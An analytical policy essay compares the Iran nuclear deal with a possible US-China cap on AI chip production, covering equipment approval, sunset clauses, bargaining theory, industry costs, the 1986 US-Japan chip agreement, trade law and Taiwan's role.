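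A service ban might take a long time to limit AI chips. Suppose China has 300 immersion tools and, without ASML's help, a tenth of the working ones fail every six months. The number would take about 16 years to fall to ten, and by the earlier estimate ten tools could still print all the AI processor dies Huawei wants in 2026. Even if a quarter failed every six months, the decline would take about six years. The true failure rate is uncertain, and engineers could slow the decline by taking parts from broken machines. China's production of ordinary chips would suffer long before its AI chip production had to stop.

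### MIRI's rule for equipment

Article VI(4) of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require the Executive Council's consensus for equipment transfers, but would presume approval for chip sales between members. The Council would at first include only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that it might later admit other countries with particular leverage over AI development, which would make the Netherlands an obvious candidate.

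The equipment rule would let China block a shipment of EUV tools to an American fab, which it cannot do today. Either country could also refuse all of the other's requests. If "equipment" included spare parts and service, a government could use such refusals to wear down its rival's fabs without breaking the agreement. If "equipment" excluded them, suppliers could raise a fab's capacity through upgrades without anyone's approval. A safer rule would presume approval for identical replacements and require consensus for anything that adds capacity.

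### Can a supplier's channel bind a country that makes its own tools?

Iran built its own centrifuges, so the procurement channel could affect only the materials and parts Iran needed from abroad, such as carbon fibre. The limit on centrifuges depended on inspectors.

China depends more on foreign suppliers for now. ASML has a monopoly on EUV tools and, according to the American Enterprise Institute, accounts for 90% of immersion tool shipments. But China is developing both kinds of tool itself, and each refusal would give it another reason to replace imports. A channel for imports could restrain China for some years, but its effect would shrink as Chinese toolmakers improved. It would also treat the two main parties unequally, because it wouldn't cover domestic shipments, such as a replacement light source sent from Cymer in California to Intel's fab in Oregon.

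An agreement could avoid both problems by requiring fabs to get approval before installing any tool or upgrade, wherever it came from. Inspectors would also have to count the machines leaving Chinese and American tool factories, as they counted rotor tubes in Iran.

The fab's own government should have to apply for approval of new tools and spare parts. During the nuclear deal's negotiations, Iran insisted that exporting governments bear this responsibility. When the UN examined suspicious shipments in 2018, Iran's ambassador pointed out that seeking approval was the exporter's job. The Washington Institute objected that Iran could have refused the goods. If the receiving government were responsible, any unapproved part in one of its fabs would count as a violation, whoever had supplied it. Inspectors would sometimes have to open a machine to find such a part, and they would have to measure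 a tool's speed to detect a software upgrade.

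## What happens when the limits expire?

Most of the Iran deal's limits had end dates, and the cap on centrifuges would have been among the first to expire. The deal's preface, quoted in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal*, said the initial limits would be followed by "a gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" towards a commercial nuclear industry. If a chip cap had a fixed end date, production could expand much faster, because companies would have years to prepare.

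### The schedule

The UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* (2016) reproduces the deal's text. The deal's timelines for sanctions and UN measures start on 18 October 2015, when it formally took effect, and those for the nuclear limits start on 16 January 2016.

| Date | What the deal scheduled |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | The EU lifts its remaining nuclear sanctions, and the US government asks Congress to end some of its own |
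| January 2024 (8 years) | Iran may start making up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, without rotors |
| July 2024 (8.5 years) | Iran may test up to 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s |
| October 2025 | The Security Council's resolution ends, and with it snapback and the procurement channel |
| January 2026 (10 years) | The cap of 5,060 IR-1s ends, as do the bans on laser enrichment and other methods; Iran may make complete IR-6s and IR-8s |
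| January 2031 (15 years) | The limits of 3.67% and 300 kg end; Iran may enrich at Fordow and build new plants |
| January 2036 (20 years) | Monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows ends |
| January 2041 (25 years) | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate ends |

Snapback would therefore have ended three months before the centrifuge cap and more than five years before the limits on uranium stockpile and enrichment level. But Iran had broken the main limits long before it declared the deal over in October 2025.

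A few duties had no end date. Iran promised never to seek nuclear weapons, and never to work on four technologies useful for designing them, such as computer models of nuclear explosions. It also agreed to send abroad all the spent fuel the rebuilt Arak reactor ever produced. For as long as its basic safeguards agreement lasted, it would tell the IAEA about new nuclear plants before building them.

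Other long-term promises were weaker. Iran said it did not "intend" to extract plutonium from spent fuel after the first 15 years. It also promised to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but as Perkovich and colleagues point out, the deal never explicitly required Iran to bring the protocol into force.

### Iran's unpublished plan

A long-term plan, not the public text, specified how fast Iran could expand after the tenth year. Iran negotiated the plan with the other parties and gave it to the IAEA. The other parties had copies, and the Obama administration gave the plan to Congress in secret. The Associated Press obtained it in July 2016, and two weeks later the Institute for Science and International Security published most of its wording.

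In years 11 to 13, Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s, raising capacity at a roughly steady rate. Iran could install 3,500 if each machine delivered 3.6 SWU a year or less, and 2,500 if each delivered 5 or more. Between those values, the number allowed fell as performance rose, so that total capacity stayed at about 12,500 SWU a year.

The rule would still have counted centrifuges that delivered 6 SWU as if they delivered 5, so 2,500 of them would have given Iran 15,000 SWU. The Institute thought this would encourage Iran to make its centrifuges spin faster.

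Iran could also test one full cascade each of IR-6s and IR-8s from the middle of year 12. Including these, the Institute estimated that total capacity would be 14,567 SWU a year at the end of year 13, about three times the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s. It divided the original breakout time of twelve months by three to get four months, two months less than it had estimated before seeing the plan. The Institute acknowledged that such simple scaling might underestimate the time. The ideal formula gives a little over three months.

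The plan contained nothing after year 13. Iran could apparently then have installed as many IR-2ms and IR-4s as it liked, although the caps on enrichment level and uranium stock would have lasted two more years. According to the Institute, Iran intended to reach 100,000 SWU a year quickly. Its supreme leader had asked for 190,000 within 15 years, which Chin and Lincy calculate would be enough for almost 50 bombs a year. By the ideal formula, breakout would take about two weeks at 100,000 SWU a year and eight days at 190,000. *Uranium*, the Belfer Center chapter, reports differing estimates of the breakout time at year 15. Some contributors expected two to three months, and others thought it could be a few weeks if the advanced machines worked well.

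The end of year 8 mattered more than the schedule suggests, because Iran could then start building up a stock of IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges. By the end of year 13, it could have made about 1,000 of each and stored most of them under IAEA monitoring. If each IR-6 had produced 6.5 SWU and each IR-8 had produced 13, as the Institute expected, the stored centrifuges could have done more enrichment than all the machines Iran was allowed to run. The Bipartisan Policy Center called this a "surge capacity". The IR-8's mechanical failures suggest that the real capacity would have been lower.

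It is also unclear how firmly the plan bound Iran. The deal described it as a set of "voluntary commitments" that Iran would keep. Chin and Lincy concluded that the plan was not binding, and the Institute doubted that the other parties could do much under the deal if Iran sped up the plan.

### Was a delay worth having?

Like Ford, other critics objected that Iran could legally build a large enrichment industry once the limits expired. Perkovich and colleagues listed this among the deal's risks and noted that nobody had said how to judge whether the industry's growth was "reasonable" or met "practical needs". The Bipartisan Policy Center added that countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which had given up enrichment, would now have reason to demand the same treatment.

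The case for the deal was that it postponed the expansion of Iran's enrichment program. *Uranium* argues that without the deal, Iran could have done this sooner and cut breakout time to weeks or days. The delay would also leave time for Iran's plans to change. Even the Institute, which was very critical of the plan, thought Iran might eventually accept that its enrichment industry had almost no chance of covering its costs, and buy fuel abroad instead.

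Some of the controls could also have been extended. The Institute suggested keeping the Security Council resolution and its procurement channel for another ten years. *Iran After Sunset*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the deal and the Non-Proliferation Treaty already provided a framework for keeping an important part of the controls. The civilian-needs test that the Carnegie Endowment saw in the deal could have justified limits after 2031. But the deal gave nobody the power to extend the enrichment limits without Iran's consent.

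The defenders have the better case on warning time up to year 13, because a breakout time of four months would still have been longer than the two to three months Iran needed before the deal. The critics have a stronger case after year 15, when Iran could have reached a breakout time of weeks while obeying every rule.

### Why an expected shift in power can break a deal

Bargaining theory helps explain why end dates cause trouble long before they arrive. Good Authority's *Bargaining theory and the Iran deal* (2013) starts from a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon made famous. War is costly for everyone, so two states that could foresee its outcome should prefer to agree on it without fighting. One reason they may fail is that a state whose power is growing can't reliably promise not to use that power later.

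In a hypothetical example, two states dispute something worth 100 a year for ten years. A war would divide it permanently and cost each side 100. The stronger state would win a 70% share if it fought today but only 40% if it fought next year, because its rival is arming.

- If it attacks now, it gets 10 × 70 − 100 = 600.
- If it waits, its rival can give it at most 100 this year. After that the rival need offer only as much as an attack would then gain, which is 9 × 40 − 100 = 260. The total is 360.

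The stronger state therefore attacks. A promise of 65 a year would have left both sides better off than war, but the rival would have no reason to keep it once it had armed. A slow shift in power is easier to bargain over than a sudden one. If the stronger state's share fell only to 67% next year, it could take the 100, attack a year later and still get 603, so it would have no reason to attack now.

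Bas and Coe, also political scientists, apply this kind of reasoning to nuclear programmes. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a rival that, without a deal, watches the programme and attacks when a bomb seems imminent. In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), they find that a deal is possible only if costly conflict would otherwise follow. Deals are most likely when a programme has barely begun or when it seems close to success. Sanctions can enforce an early deal, but a late one has to offer the state more and is backed by the threat of immediate conflict. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and keep building. Bas and Coe report that the historical record supports these predictions.

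The 2015 deal resembles a late deal in that Iran was a few months from being able to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, and the terms let it keep enriching. But the threat written into the 2015 deal was the return of sanctions.

Spaniel (2019) is more optimistic about deals in which one state offers another concessions not to build nuclear weapons. In his model, these deals can last because the state making the concessions knows that its rival will start building if they stop. Iran's actions after the United States withdrew fit this model, but the prospect of them was evidently not enough to keep the United States in the deal.

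An end date can force a decision. The European governments triggered snapback, the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, shortly before their right to use it expired, although Iran's breaches gave them another reason to act.

When a cap on chip production ended, power would shift suddenly if one country could expand faster than another. Each country would want to prepare before the end date, and might leave the agreement early if it thought the other was further ahead. If the parties had to negotiate a renewal, a country with fabs ready to start could also demand better terms, much like a state that holds out for the late deal Bas and Coe describe.

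### A cap that ends and a cap that rises

A fixed cap becomes more restrictive every year if demand grows. If demand kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as recent additions to the world's stock of AI chips have, it would reach ten times the cap in about two and a half years. Even at 30% a year, it would reach nearly 14 times the cap after ten years. Companies would then have a strong reason to build factory shells, train staff and order tools before the cap ended. Companies can also plan around the date when the ten-year American guardrails end.

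Preparation could greatly shorten the wait. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024. A company with a finished building and trained staff would mainly need to install and test its tools, which might take less than a year. An empty fab resembles the centrifuges without rotors that Iran was allowed to make from the end of year 8, since both are nearly complete but lack the parts needed to make chips or enrich uranium.

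The table below compares a cap that stays fixed for ten years and then ends with two caps that rise every year and have no end date. As in the earlier example, the country has no usable chips and can make 20,000 H100-equivalents a month. In this example, demand grows by 30% a year, and companies have prepared well enough to meet it all a year after the fixed cap ends. Each cell gives full-speed monthly output and the breakout time for the same training run of 10²⁷ operations. The figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

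| Time | Fixed, ends after 10 years | Rises 5% a year | Rises 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20,000 (19.5 months) | 20,000 (19.5 months) | 20,000 (19.5 months) |
| After 5 years | 20,000 (19.5 months) | 25,500 (16.4 months) | 49,800 (10.8 months) |
| After 10 years | 20,000 (19.5 months) | 32,600 (13.9 months) | 123,800 (7.3 months) |
| After 11 years | 358,000 (5.8 months) | 34,200 (13.5 months) | 148,600 (7.0 months) |

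The fixed cap gives the most warning time for a decade, but that time then falls by more than a year within twelve months. If the cap rises by 5% a year, breakout time stays above a year for nearly 15 years, but the cap would meet only about 12% of demand by year 10. If it rises by 20% a year, it would meet 45% of demand by then, but breakout time would fall below a year after about four years. Iran's long-term plan was steeper, rising from 5,060 to 12,500 SWU in three years, or about 35% a year.

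All these figures assume that the prohibited run always needs 290,000 H100s and that new chips go to sites where the country can't use them for such a run. If better algorithms kept cutting the requirement threefold a year, then after three years even the fixed cap would give only about five and a half months' warning. A rising cap therefore makes sense only if the agreement also slows research on those algorithms, or if governments come to think that larger training runs are safe.

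### Other ways to end or relax a cap

If the parties vote on renewal, the most important choice is what happens when they disagree. If the cap lapses unless everyone renews it, any party can end it by refusing. If it continues unless everyone agrees to lift it, any party can keep it in place. Snapback worked the second way, since sanctions returned by default. Foreign ministers from the parties to the Iran deal were to review progress every two years, but they could adopt decisions only by consensus, so Iran could have blocked an extension.

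The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 and required its members to decide by majority vote, after 25 years, whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent. A majority vote can work among well over a hundred states, but not in an agreement that depends on the United States and China.

Governments could instead tie the end of the cap to safety conditions. The Iran deal did something similar with sanctions. The EU's second round of relief was due after eight years, or earlier if the IAEA reached the "broader conclusion". SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, explains that this conclusion means all nuclear material is in peaceful use and there are no signs of undeclared material or activities. The condition could bring the relief forward but could not delay it past eight years.

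A chip agreement would need the opposite rule, under which the cap would end only after both a minimum period had passed and the conditions had been met. Inspectors could judge some conditions fairly objectively, such as whether they had accounted for every registered chip for several years. It would be much harder to decide whether advanced AI is safe, because no accepted test exists. A country that benefited from the cap could keep disputing the evidence, so before the cap took effect, the parties would need to agree on the test and on who would apply it.

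It would be easier to win support for a cap tied to civilian demand, but the cap would be harder to enforce because companies can find civilian uses for almost any number of AI chips. A reactor, by contrast, needs an amount of fuel that can be calculated.

The remaining option is to set no end date and hold regular reviews. Companies would then have no deadline to prepare for, but any country could still withdraw. Such an agreement may also be hard to negotiate. In June 2026, American and Iranian negotiators were reportedly considering halting enrichment for 15 to 20 years, according to the Latin Times' *U.S. and Iran Reportedly Weigh Memorandum That Would Freeze Enrichment* (2026). By November, Trump wanted a deal that would outlast his presidency, according to Daily Pakistan's *Trump seeks 'Forever Nuclear Deal' with Iran* (2026).

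For chips, the safest of these designs is probably a cap that has no end date and rises slowly by default, with reviews at which the parties can change the rate. The rate should start low, because either the United States or China could block a later cut. Companies would be able to plan for modest growth, and years of pent-up demand would not be released all at once. If the parties did set an end date, monitoring should last longer than the cap, as the Iran deal's monitoring of rotor tubes was meant to. Inspectors could keep counting lithography tools after the cap ended and see how fast each country was expanding its capacity.

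## Would chipmaking countries accept limits like those Iran accepted?

Chipmaking countries would almost certainly not accept such limits at present. Iran limited a small state-run programme because stronger governments offered to lift sanctions. A chip cap would bind the strongest governments and could cost their companies hundreds of billions of dollars a year in sales. The United States and China might still accept a cap if each cared more about stopping the other's expansion than about continuing its own, but neither government has publicly proposed one.

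### Who would have to agree?

Seven countries and the EU made the 2015 deal, and only Iran had to cut anything. A chip cap would be much harder to negotiate because the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would all have to restrict companies that bring them jobs, tax revenue and influence.

The small number of suppliers helps a little. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each nuclear item on the main international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A country that wanted to build advanced fabs outside the cap would need help from several of these suppliers, and any one of them could stop it by refusing. But a supplier's government could also undermine the cap by staying out of the agreement and letting sales continue.

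Powerful countries have sometimes agreed to limit their own weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, under which Washington and Moscow each phased out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. Politically, these treaties resemble a chip cap more than the Iran deal does, because each side accepted limits in order to restrain the other.

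Arms control treaties depend on relations between the parties. Russia stopped inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, blaming Western support for Ukraine (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*). Both countries said they would still keep to the warhead limits, which was easier because neither had companies waiting to sell more warheads. Keeping to a chip cap after suspending an agreement would be harder because chipmakers would have customers ready to buy.

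### What would a cap cost?

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. At that rate, its data-centre business, which sells networking equipment as well as chips, brings in about $430 billion a year, roughly the size of Iran's economy. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion that quarter and expected revenue of about $130 billion in the next (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026).

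A sudden cap would also disrupt orders that companies had already placed. Nvidia's supply commitments had reached $390 billion, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Several years' notice would reduce the disruption but give companies and governments time to stockpile chips.

Iran gave up very little commercially. Russia supplied the fuel for its only power reactor, so the limits on enrichment did not reduce Iran's electricity supply. AI chips, by contrast, already have customers in almost every industry, and each would have a reason to oppose a cap.

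Chipmakers might not lose from a mild cap, because scarcity raises prices. Suppose a cap halves the number of AI chips sold. If each 1% price rise reduces demand by 1%, the price doubles and revenue stays the same. If it reduces demand by only 0.5%, the price quadruples and revenue doubles. If it reduces demand by 2%, the price rises by about 41% and revenue drops by 29%. Nobody knows which case is closest for AI chips.

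A cap tight enough to give a year's warning would be far harsher. The earlier ceiling of 41,000 H100-equivalents a month is about 1.5% of world output in late 2026, so prices would have to rise about 66-fold to keep revenue unchanged. Even a mild cap would hurt toolmakers such as ASML, because they sell the equipment for new capacity and would not benefit from higher chip prices.

The memory market in 2026 shows how scarcity in one part of the industry can affect buyers elsewhere. As AI companies bought more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacturers moved production towards it and made less of the ordinary memory used in phones and computers. In January the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM, the main type of computer memory, would rise by 55 to 60% in one quarter. By July prices were high enough that some manufacturers had moved production back to ordinary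 memory, according to ASML's management.

The effect of a cap on these prices would depend on which memory it covered. A limit on all memory wafers would make the shortage worse, while a limit on HBM alone would free wafers for ordinary memory and probably make phones and computers cheaper. Governments could use the prospect of lower prices to win over some buyers, though the cloud companies would still object.

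Owners would also want compensation. Under the US Constitution, the government may take private property for public use if it pays the owner, and Scher and colleagues suggest this as one legal route for moving chips into monitored facilities. They put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents that made up the American share of the world's stock in mid-2026 would cost almost $700 billion. The true figure would probably be lower, because used chips lose value and newer ones provide more computing power for the money.

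A limit on future production would leave the owners with their fabs, so American courts might not require compensation. Not compensating the companies would save public money but give them more reason to fight the cap. Iran's government both made the concessions and received the sanctions relief, so it had no comparable group of private owners to satisfy.

### The 1986 semiconductor agreement

The nearest precedent for governments managing chip output together is a trade agreement that the United States and Japan signed in September 1986. Japanese companies had raised their share of the DRAM market from under 30% to about 75% in eight years, and American competitors accused them of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices. According to *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996), Japan gave in to avoid American duties, agreeing to prevent dumping and to help foreign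 companies win 20% of its chip market within five years.

Under the agreement, both governments were also to refrain from policies that stimulated "inordinate increases" in capacity, according to the text in The Wire China's *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (2024). But the clause set no numerical limit and applied only to government policies, so companies could still build as many fabs as they liked.

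Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had promised results that only private companies could deliver, and it had no legal power to set their output. It published quarterly forecasts of demand and urged companies to produce accordingly, and in February 1987 it recommended a 10% cut. It could also put pressure on exporters through licences. In January 1987 it began requiring licences for shipments worth more than 50,000 yen, down from 1 million, and some applications took months.

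The guidance seems to have affected some companies strongly. According to Tech Monitor, Toshiba said MITI quotas governed its production of one-megabit memory chips and that it was making 50% fewer than it had planned for 1987. MITI denied setting any limits. Other companies complied only reluctantly at first, and the American government lost patience.

In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* reports that the tariffs persuaded companies to follow MITI more closely, and that some MITI officials were secretly pleased. The administration had attributed $135 million of the total to dumping in other countries, and it lifted the tariffs on that portion in two steps by November as Japan complied.

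Prices rose when they would normally have fallen. A 256-kilobit DRAM chip cost about $2.20 at the end of 1986 and $3.50 two years later. Irwin attributes the jump mainly to a boom in computer sales combined with the production cuts, which by then had also discouraged investment in new capacity. The two causes are hard to separate, but the cuts clearly left the industry less able to meet the demand.

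The higher prices helped the Japanese manufacturers that the United States had accused, which made about $1.2 billion in profit on one-megabit chips in 1988. South Korean companies, which the agreement did not cover, used the opportunity to enter the market faster. By one rough estimate, American buyers lost $1.2 billion a year, while American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign ones gained $835 million. A cap on AI chips would similarly reward any capable country that stayed outside it.

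Buyers also evaded the controls. When chips were cheaper in Asia than in the United States, traders reportedly flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them over the border by car. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 was worth some $50,000 a trip. AI chips cost thousands of times more, so smuggling them would be far more tempting.

American computer makers eventually organised against the agreement. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a lobby group in 1989, and the 1991 renewal dropped the price floors on chips sold in the United States. Today's buyers would probably act sooner. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter and already have lobbyists in every major capital.

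### Trade and competition law

The European Community complained about the 1986 agreement under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose rules the World Trade Organization now administers. Article XI of GATT prohibits most restrictions on exports other than taxes and duties. Japan argued that its guidance was not a restriction because companies were free to ignore it.

The GATT panel that heard the case disagreed in *Japan: Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988). It found that companies had strong enough reasons to obey the guidance and that the restrictions depended on government action, and concluded that the guidance differed from a binding rule only in form. MITI's production forecasts had reinforced the restrictions. Japan then agreed to stop monitoring the prices of chips sold to countries other than the United States.

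The ruling was about exports, so a limit on total production that treated domestic and foreign buyers alike might be lawful. Export licences that enforced the limit would be easier to challenge. Governments would probably defend them under GATT's national security exception, which they have used more freely in recent years. Trade law could complicate a cap but would be unlikely to stop one that the major powers wanted.

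Competition law is another reason to put the limits in legislation, because a company that obeys a legal limit is not joining a cartel. Japanese antitrust law prohibited companies from agreeing on how much to produce, so MITI had to ask each one to adjust "voluntarily". In talks with Japan in 1982, American officials would collect data on the number of chips shipped but not on their prices, because the Justice Department thought sharing prices might amount to price fixing.

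A legal cap could still make collusion easier. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* cites evidence that the restrictions helped Japanese companies coordinate without an explicit agreement, since DRAM prices in the United States stayed well above the official floors even after MITI began to intervene less. The danger would be greatest in HBM, which only three companies make. Two of them, Samsung and SK Hynix, agreed in 2005 to plead guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices. Inspectors would need to keep each company's output figures secret from its competitors.

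### What would replace sanctions relief and snapback?

Countries without advanced fabs might join an agreement in return for chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes letting only countries with approved safety rules import the most advanced chips. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, while the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and work towards disarmament. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes earlier work that treats this bargain as a model for AI. A tight production cap, though, would leave few chips to share.

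Neither the United States nor China could offer the other sanctions relief as both did for Iran. Each would benefit mainly from the other's limits on chip production. China might ask the United States to lift its export controls on chipmaking tools, but more tools would increase the capacity that the cap was meant to limit. China would also remember that the United States left the Iran deal while Iran was complying.

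Snapback would be even harder to replace, because the United States and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council. Scher and Thiergart suggest that members could share a list of countries to which they restrict chip exports, with an international authority issuing licences. They think it would be difficult to keep this system working if a member decided to break the agreement. It would work better against a small country that needed imports than against the United States or China.

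Countries could also suspend access to each other's markets, one of the graduated penalties that *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) suggests. The American tariffs on Japan in 1987 worked roughly this way, and officials removed them as Japan complied. But Japan relied on the United States for defence as well as for exports. When the United States raised tariffs on China in 2025, China responded by restricting rare earth exports, and the two sides agreed a truce.

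If one side broke a chip cap, the other's most credible response would be to restart its own fabs. It could do this without a vote or help from allies, but the first new chips would take about five months to arrive. Restarting would also end the agreement, so governments would need lesser penalties for small violations, such as extra inspections or a temporary cut in the offender's quota.

### How could Taiwan take part?

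A cap that left out Taiwan would miss most of the world's AI chips. China objects to anything that treats the island as a state, so Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and IAEA inspectors visit its nuclear sites under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA. For chips, Taiwan could make a similar declaration and accept routine and short-notice inspections.

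Nuclear inspectors have worked in Taiwan for decades without a settlement of whether Taiwan is a country, so the precedent offers a good answer to the question of legal form. But those inspections affected a small industry that depended on American technology and fuel. Tung, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, calls the island an "indispensable anchor" of the world's digital infrastructure, and many Taiwanese believe that foreign dependence on Taiwan's chips makes other countries more likely to help defend it.

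The draft by Scher and colleagues would give China considerable influence over the chip industry. At first only China and the United States would sit on the Executive Council, which would decide overall policy and approve short-notice inspections, so Taiwan would have no vote. Taiwan would be particularly unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors to its fabs, since they could learn trade secrets and report to a government that threatens to take the island by force. It would more readily accept inspectors from a neutral agency, as it has at its nuclear sites.

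National quotas would also require a decision about how to count Taiwan's output. If it counted towards an American quota, China could object that Washington was treating the island as its own. China would see a separate quota for Taiwan as recognition of a state. Setting limits for individual fabs would avoid naming a country, but the limits would still have to account for who could use each fab in a crisis. China would regard TSMC's capacity as available to the United States, while American planners would worry that China might seize it.

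A cap might benefit Taiwan in some ways. If it also restricted new fabs elsewhere, it would preserve Taiwan's share of production and slow American, Japanese and European efforts to depend on it less. The United States would have to accept a dependence that both parties in Congress have spent years trying to reduce.

### Would the United States and China agree?

Current policy in both the United States and China works against such limits. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 made American dominance an explicit goal, and the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and the tools to make them. China is trying to build a supply chain that does not need American technology. Three days after the American plan was published, China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, but not limits on chip production. Nvidia assumed no sales of data-centre computing chips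 in China in its forecast for the quarter after October 2026, according to secwatch.observer.

Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. At a summit in Britain in 2023, both had joined more than 20 other governments in recognising risks from the misuse of advanced AI and from systems that do not act as people intend. A production cap would require a much greater sacrifice from them than recognising those risks did.

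Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American government that wanted more time for safety research would therefore need China to stop too. China has much less computing power and might welcome a limit on how far the United States could pull ahead. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues could also appeal to governments that worry more about unemployment or cyberattacks than about losing control of AI.

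Scher and colleagues accept the main American argument against a deal, that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". If that lead brings only a temporary advantage, giving it up may be worth the added safety. But Daley explains that if a large enough lead would become permanent and decisive, the leader would gain more by continuing, and no method of verification would change that.

Whether a government would accept a cap therefore depends more on its beliefs about AI than on the cap's details. The draft agreement is persuasive only to governments that think superintelligence would be uncontrollable, since they have little reason to want it first. Recent policy suggests that both countries are closer to believing they could control it, which gives them a strong reason to want it first.

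Even governments that wanted limits could fail to agree on how to check them. In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, Daley writes, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They could not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which most needed on-site inspections. Negotiators on chips might similarly settle for limiting EUV tools, which are easy to count, and leave out the immersion tools that China uses.

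### Would a cap freeze the leader's advantage?

China could object that a cap would make its disadvantage permanent. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and that ratio would stay the same if each country could make or buy new chips only in proportion to its current share.

An equal allowance would gradually close the gap because chips wear out. Suppose each country could add a million H100-equivalents a year, about 3% of current world output, and half of all existing chips failed every three years. In six years, the American stock would fall from about 22 million to 8.8 million, while China's would rise from 3.1 million to 4.0 million. The ratio would then be a little over two to one, and after nine years it would be about 1.6 to one. The objection therefore holds for a proportional cap only.

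An equal cap would be difficult because the United States would have to give up far more than other countries. The Washington Naval Treaty instead set unequal limits, allowing Japan three tonnes of battleships for every five allowed to each of the United States and Britain. Japan accepted this partly because the United States could have outbuilt it by much more without a treaty. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

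China's choice would depend on what it expected to happen without a cap. The United States is adding several times as many chips as China each year, and if China thought the gap would keep growing, it could find even a proportional limit attractive. If it expected its own fabs to catch up within a decade, it would have good reason to refuse. A schedule that began with current shares and moved slowly towards equal allowances might suit both countries, but the United States would have to trust that the agreement would still be worth keeping once its advantage was gone.

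Under Daley's much less demanding proposal, the United States and China would declare any training run above an agreed size and let monitors check it, but could continue to develop AI and build chips. This would give each country some warning of the other's progress, but it would not lengthen breakout time. It could also give the two governments experience inspecting each other before they considered a cap.
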